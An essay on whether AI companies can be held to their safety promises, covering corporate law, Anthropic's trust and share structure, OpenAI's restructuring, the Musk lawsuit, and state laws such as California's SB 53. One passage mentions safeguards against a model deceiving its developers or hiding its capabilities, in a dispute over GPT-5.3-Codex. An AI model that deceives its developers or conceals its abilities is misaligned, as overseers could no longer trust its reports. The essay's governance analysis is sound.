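Suppose two companies could each gain $5 billion by breaking a promise, and each has a reputation worth $9 billion. One keeps its promise because that is more profitable, and the other because it gave its word. Outsiders see the same behaviour from both until competition intensifies and the value of each reputation falls to $1.2 billion. The first company then breaks its promise, though it is no less honest than before.

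For Bennett, trust is confidence that a commitment will motivate someone. By that definition, we could rely on the calculating company while its reputation was worth enough, but we had no grounds to trust it. Real companies usually have mixed motives, so it is more useful to ask how much a company would give up for a promise beyond what its reputation justifies. If its leaders would sacrifice another $2 billion because they had given their word, they would resist temptations of up to about $3.2 billion. That makes them somewhat trustworthy, but they would still give in to the $5 billion temptation.

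For most promises, it is enough that a company reliably keeps its word, even if it does so only to protect its reputation. That motive is least dependable for promises about what the company will do when it is close to winning the AI race, because its reputation may then be worth very little to it.

Self-interest could still lead owners to choose leaders who are honest even when honesty is unprofitable. Shleifer and Summers argued that managers whom people trust for their character can make better deals than those who have to rely on their reputation. Such people have usually left a long public record of how they treat their commitments by the time they reach the top, so a board can look for them. But honest leaders help only if they are still in charge when a promise becomes expensive, which is when the owners have most to gain by replacing them.

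## Can law and company structure hold a company to its word?

If owners gain most by replacing honest leaders when a promise becomes expensive to keep, a company can protect the promise by deciding in advance who may replace its leaders. Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried this, using unusual boards and kinds of shares. Legislators in several American states have instead made some published safety policies enforceable.

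### What a public benefit corporation must do

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's main business. Delaware offers this legal form to companies with a purpose besides profit. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company run it for its stockholders, but directors of a public benefit corporation must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated public purpose. Anthropic lists these three considerations in its *Form S-1* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

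This duty is weaker than it sounds, because the statute doesn't set weights for the three interests. Directors satisfy the law when balancing them if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and don't make a decision that no person of sound judgement would approve. A board could probably pass that test whether it paused training for a year or refused to pause at all. The company must report to its stockholders at least every two years on how it has pursued its purpose, but by default it needn't publish the report or have an outsider check it.

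Very few people can sue the directors for neglecting the company's public purpose. Members of the public can't, because the directors owe them no duty on account of that purpose. Stockholders can, if together they own at least 2% of the company's shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. When Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, the company was worth about $1.1 trillion at the offer price of $83, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). At that price, a 2% stake would cost $22 billion, while $2 million would buy about 24,100 shares. The listing made it much easier to bring a case, and a campaign group could now raise the money. But an investor with $2 million at stake is more likely to complain that the company has been too careful.

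The legal form mainly permits directors to put safety ahead of profit, and it doesn't oblige Anthropic to keep any particular promise. The permission still has some value, because if Anthropic later drops a safety promise, it can't plausibly claim that its duty to shareholders left it no choice. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that the company has warned investors that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its "short, medium or long-term financial interests".

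### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

In 2023, Anthropic added a second safeguard by creating a special class of shares, Class T, and giving them to a trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The shares pay nothing, but they let the trustees elect and remove some of the directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), an article by lawyers who worked on the arrangement, explains that the trustees would at first choose one of five directors, then two, and eventually three. The board has since grown to seven directors, of whom the Trust chooses four.

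The Trust has five seats. Existing trustees choose new trustees "in consultation with Anthropic", Anthropic (2026) said when two founding trustees left that January. Only one of the original five, the global health executive Neil "Buddy" Shah, still serves. By October 2026 he chaired a group that included a national security specialist, a physicist and the former Federal Reserve head Ben Bernanke, and one seat was empty, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the group looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

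Anthropic describes the Trust as "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI", but the check is indirect. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the company's share filing denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, they also cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves and would have to work through the directors they elect.

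### Is the Trust powerless?

The blog AI Lab Watch made the best-known case against the Trust. Anthropic had said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, but it hadn't said how large. A few big investors, such as Amazon and Google, might hold enough shares to form that supermajority. They might never need to vote, because trustees who knew they could lose their powers might avoid using them. AI Lab Watch accepted that somebody might need to step in if the Trust collapsed or behaved badly, but it objected that Anthropic was asking for credit for a safeguard while withholding the terms that would show whether it worked.

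After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days, TIME reported that Anthropic's general counsel had been telling investors that the same thing couldn't happen at Anthropic. That assurance undermines any safeguard meant to reassure the public by being able to remove the company's leaders.

The Anthropic employee whom readers questioned in November 2025 thought critics had misunderstood the company's charter. He wrote that the Trust's right to choose a majority of the board could not be changed without the Trust's approval, except through some extremely difficult amendments. He also said he would resign if the Trust were abolished without a good replacement. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) partly confirmed his account of the charter in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, finding nothing in the version in force in October 2026 that let other shareholders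 override the Trust. Any such power had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic hadn't published. A separate voting agreement, which might require the Trust to appoint certain directors, was also private.

As far as anyone outside could tell, the defenders were mostly right on the legal question. The critics had a better argument about how the trustees had used their power. Vox had reported that the trustees would elect their first director in autumn 2023, but they didn't until May 2024. One critic said that by late 2025 they had been entitled to choose a majority of directors for almost a year and hadn't done so. The employee answered that there was no deadline and that it was fine to take a few months to find the right person.

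The trustees finally got their majority in April 2026, when they appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. In May another of their directors, Jay Kreps, resigned, which left the board evenly split between the Trust's appointees and other directors. His seat was still empty on 7 October, and under the charter at that time Anthropic's chief executive broke ties. So the Trust had a majority for only a few weeks between April and 7 October, and it didn't have one in February, when the board approved the rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy.

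The same critic suggested some remedies. The trustees could hire staff of their own, or one of them could do the job full time. A safety researcher whom Anthropic couldn't dismiss could report to them directly. Dario Amodei could tell his staff clearly that he wouldn't manoeuvre aggressively against the board if it tried to remove him, though outsiders could check this only if he also said it in public. The last suggestion matters because a board with the legal power to dismiss a chief executive doesn't really control him if it can't withstand the loss of the staff who would leave with him. OpenAI's board had full legal power to dismiss Altman, but it couldn't keep him out because nearly all the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft.

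### What changed when Anthropic listed its shares

Before the listing, Anthropic created another special share, Class F, and gave it to a company owned by its seven co-founders. It carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters that stockholders decide, however many other shares exist. Lichtenberg explains that if most of the founders can't agree on how to use it, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. The Trust's share has no expiry date, but Lichtenberg notes that the Class F share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

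Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* gives the most detailed account of who now chooses the board.

| Seats | Who fills them |
|---|---|
| Three | The Trust |
| Three | The other stockholders, among whom the founders have a majority |
| One | The Trust nominates, but the board's nominating committee must consent |

The founders are likely to control the nominating committee, according to the same account. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on the committee. Nasdaq's rules normally require independent directors to choose nominees, but they exempt a company that somebody controls. Anthropic qualifies for the exemption because of the Trust's power over the board.

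If the trustees decided that Dario Amodei had broken a serious safety promise and should be removed, they could fill three seats with people who agreed, and the founders could fill three with people who didn't. The seventh director would have the deciding vote, and the trustees couldn't appoint or remove that director without the committee's consent. If this account is right, the Trust can rely on its majority only as long as the founders don't oppose it. Mowshowitz also concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

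This structure is well designed against the danger Shleifer and Summers described, in which new owners profit by breaking old understandings. Public shareholders can't outvote the founders or the Trust, so they can't replace honest leaders with more obliging ones. The structure offers less protection against leaders who change their own minds. In the disputes over the frontier and the promise to pause, nobody has shown that investors forced Anthropic to change its position. Its leaders came to think the old position was wrong, and they now have more formal power than before.

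Even a powerful Trust would protect Anthropic's mission rather than its promises. Trustees who believed that a pause would let worse companies shape the future of AI could approve breaking a promise to pause and still be doing their job as they understood it.

### What OpenAI told two attorneys general

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its founders announced that it would try to benefit humanity without needing to make money, and its certificate of incorporation ruled out private gain. In 2019 it set up a business, controlled by the nonprofit, that could take investment but capped what investors could earn. In December 2024 it proposed to turn the business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. After objections from former employees, charities and others, it announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control.

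The new structure took effect in October 2025 and removed the cap on investors' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owned about 26% of the business, and Microsoft owned about 27%. The Foundation kept the right to appoint and remove the directors of the business, though at first nearly the same people sat on both boards.

The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it operates, supervise charities. OpenAI needed them not to oppose its restructuring, so it made several commitments to them. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation can order the company to hold back a model. OpenAI must also tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

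These undertakings go further than the duty to balance because they exclude profit from some decisions altogether. They also avoid the main difficulty with public pledges, that nobody knows who could release the company from them. OpenAI made its promise to two named officials, who can ask questions, go to court or agree to a change, so an engineer who wants to know whether an undertaking still holds can find out whom to ask. But the officials' successors may care less, and a governor's race or a budget cut could affect how closely anyone watches.

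### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, sued in 2024 to hold it to its original statements. He withdrew the case and then sued again in federal court. He argued that Altman and Greg Brockman had taken his money for a charity and then turned the charity into a business that enriched them. OpenAI answered that Musk had himself favoured a for-profit company in 2017, as long as he controlled it, and that he was now trying to hurt a competitor of his own company, xAI.

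The evidence included private notes Brockman wrote in 2017. In one he worried that if the founders told Musk they were committed to the nonprofit and then changed its form three months later, they would have lied. OpenAI said Musk's lawyers had taken the notes out of context. The notes show, at least, that one founder understood the difference between a plan and a commitment and saw that Musk might be relying on a commitment.

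In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled that there was enough evidence for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI to go to trial. That May the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding. OpenAI's win doesn't establish that its founding statements were never binding. Time limits on lawsuits exist because memories fade and people need to get on with their affairs, so a late claim can fail even if a promise was broken.

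The case was therefore a disappointing test of whether founding statements bind a company, but it did show how few people could bring such a suit. Musk could sue because he was a large donor. An engineer who took a lower salary at OpenAI because it was a charity, or a member of the public it had promised to benefit, would have had a much harder time getting into court. The attorneys general got more from OpenAI by negotiating before the change than Musk did by suing after years of changes.

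### California makes companies follow their own policies

California's SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Each must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover subjects including thresholds for catastrophic risk, safeguards, the security of model weights and the use of models inside the company, but the company decides what to promise about each.

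The law also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risks of their models or how they manage those risks. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they are following their frameworks. Neither rule covers statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation.

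A company can change its framework whenever it likes, but if the change is material, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The same rule would apply to Larkfield, the invented company that promised testers 90 days with each new model, if it were large enough for the law to cover it.

| What Larkfield does | Position under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Puts the 90 days in its framework, gives testers 30 and says nothing | It has violated the law |
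| Does the same and reports that it followed its framework | It has also made a false statement |
| Changes the framework to 30 days, then publishes the new text and its reasons in time | It has complied |
| Promises only "adequate time for testing" | A violation would be hard to prove |
| Promises the 90 days in a blog post and leaves them out of the framework | It has no duty to keep the promise, but may not mislead people about how it manages catastrophic risk |

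SB 53 comes very close to the everyday standard, since it requires a company either to do what it said or to explain publicly why it changed its plans. But the explanation can come after the change. Larkfield could shorten the testing period on 1 September, release its model the next day and publish its reasons on 30 September, too late for the testers and hospitals to use them. Requiring companies to publish their reasons 30 days before a change, except in emergencies, would be a small burden on an honest company and would give everyone else time to respond.

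### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as having "High" hacking capability under its own framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog, soon alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53. It said the framework required extra safeguards for a model at that level against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving its developers or hiding what it could do, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

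OpenAI said it had complied. It interpreted the framework as requiring those safeguards only for models that combined High hacking capability with the ability to work on their own for long periods, and it didn't think GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it would clarify it. The Midas Project thought the wording was clear. There seems to have been no ruling on the complaint.

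The dispute is over whether the rule included a second condition, a problem that also arose with the directors' vote on a pause. Courts often read an ambiguous contract clause against the party that wrote it, because that party could have made it clear. The same approach would make sense here, since OpenAI had months to clarify the framework before the law took effect and outsiders had no say in the drafting. Companies will also write more ambiguous rules if the ambiguity is read in their favor.

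OpenAI might have had a good reason to release the model without the extra safeguards. If so, SB 53 would have allowed it to amend its framework first and publish the reason. The allegation is serious even if the model did no harm, because the law lets companies choose their own rules, and in return they should at least follow those rules or change them openly.

### New York, Illinois and the Federal Trade Commission

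The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, whatever their own policies allowed. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. The act, in force from January 2027, still goes further than California's in places. Companies must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, where California normally allows 15 days, and fines rise to $3 million for repeated violations.

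Illinois' SB 315 mainly adds a yearly audit. A duty to follow a policy does little if nobody can see what a company does. Under SB 53, a prosecutor will mostly learn of a breach the company doesn't announce from the company's reports or from an employee who speaks up. An auditor could ask for the release schedule and the test results and compare them with the framework. But KPMG altered audit work and Andersen destroyed documents, so auditors need watching too, especially if the company they audit can choose and dismiss them.

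The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can already act against deceptive statements by almost any business. It must show that a statement or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their choices, but not that anyone meant to deceive them. It has long applied this power to privacy policies, which companies once published voluntarily, as they now do with safety pledges.

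One of those cases involved a company that revised its promise. Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading course, had promised not to share customers' personal information without their consent. It rented the information to marketers, then changed its policy to permit this and applied the new policy to people who had signed up under the old one. In 2004 the FTC treated this retroactive change as unlawful, even though the company had published the new text. Gateway settled and gave up the $4,608 it had earned from renting the information.

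The principle, which is more useful than the sum, is that a company can change its policy for the future, but that doesn't free it to apply the change to people who have already acted on the old one. If regulators applied this to AI, Larkfield could shorten its testing period for next year's customers, but would have to deal separately with the hospital that chose its current model because of the 90-day testing period. However, the FTC's power covers consumers, and a promise to pause training mostly protects people who have bought nothing. The agency also usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind.

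Anthropic's listing brought in another set of rules, under which investors can sue a company that misleads them when it sells its shares. Mowshowitz reports that the company told investors it would go ahead with embedded evaluators but would not slow down on its own. If it had secretly decided before filing to abandon the evaluators, an investor could have a claim. But investors recover money only for a fall in the share price, and the price may well rise when a company drops an expensive safety measure.

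### Promising less

If the law requires a company to follow its published policy, the company can be punished for silently breaking the policy but can still revise it openly. This is sensible, because silent breaches do more to stop people from relying on what a company publishes. But it also gives a careful lawyer reason to advise a company to promise less. Before SB 53, an ambitious framework attracted staff and goodwill, and missing part of it led to some criticism. Now the attorney general can also enforce each ambitious sentence.

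Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the California law, and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. The separation is not necessarily cynical, since a legal document and a statement of aims serve different readers. But it lets the company put only what it is sure it can do in the enforceable document and leave its more ambitious aims in the voluntary one. A reader who knows that California requires Anthropic to follow "its framework" may wrongly assume that this covers the better-known Responsible Scaling Policy, with its safety levels.

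If enforcement leads a company to replace a bold promise it wouldn't keep with a modest one it will, people can plan better. Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause would have been more useful if a lawyer had asked at the time whether the company would keep it when facing a reckless competitor. But enforcement does harm when it deters a company from making a bold promise that it would have kept, at least partly out of embarrassment. A legislature can limit that harm by setting a minimum standard, as New York first tried to do, so that companies can't keep lowering their standards just by announcing the change.

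The fines alone are unlikely to change much. Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which means it took in the equivalent of California's maximum penalty for one violation about every eight minutes. The law may do more by exposing broken promises. The company in the previous section that would break a promise for $5 billion had only a 50% chance of being found out. If audits and protected whistleblowers raised that chance to 80%, its expected loss would rise from $4.5 billion to $7.2 billion, which is more than it would gain, so it would keep its promise. An official finding would also make it harder for a company to argue afterwards that it had made no promise.

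### Does enforcement make trust unnecessary?

On one view, all this shows that the public should stop asking whether AI companies can be trusted. Schneier wants governments to make companies reliable, and people don't need to trust a supplier that will be caught and punished if it cheats. For example, people can rely on a lift's inspection certificate without knowing whether the manufacturer is sincere.

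The view suits AI less than it suits dangers that inspectors understand well, because regulators are still working out what to test for, and much of what they know comes from the companies. Under SB 53, a company chooses its own thresholds, runs most of the tests and writes the reports. An official who reads that a model is below a threshold has to decide whether to believe the people who tested it. Most of the promises AI companies make are also outside any framework, so a law about frameworks doesn't affect them.

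The philosopher Onora O'Neill made this point more generally in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*. She argued that people don't need trust where they have proof, but they seldom have proof of what others will do. A guarantee helps only if it comes from someone trustworthy, and the same is true of a second guarantee added to back up the first. An audit of an AI company replaces trust in its managers with trust in the auditor, which is an improvement only if the auditor is more trustworthy.

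O'Neill wanted institutions to give accounts of their work that outsiders could question and check, and to have enough freedom to do that work well. She objected to the kind of accountability then spreading through British schools and hospitals, in which professionals spent their time meeting targets that were easy to measure but gave the public little information about the quality of their work. She also doubted that publishing more information would restore trust, since people can publish a great deal and still deceive. The aim was for people to give or refuse trust according to whether it was deserved.

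A badly designed AI law could easily repeat the mistake she described. A company might publish 80 pages covering every heading in California's list without making clear whether it would delay a dangerous model. An auditor who only checked that each document existed would make this worse, because the public would take the audit as reassurance.

Enforcement that produced honest, checkable accounts would give people evidence for deciding whether to trust a company. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of safety tests three days late, a delay that outsiders probably wouldn't have noticed otherwise. Readers had to take its word that it had found nothing worse. If an independent auditor had examined the same records, readers would have had good reason to believe the company's next report if the auditor found only the same small lapses, or to doubt it if the auditor found a larger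 one.
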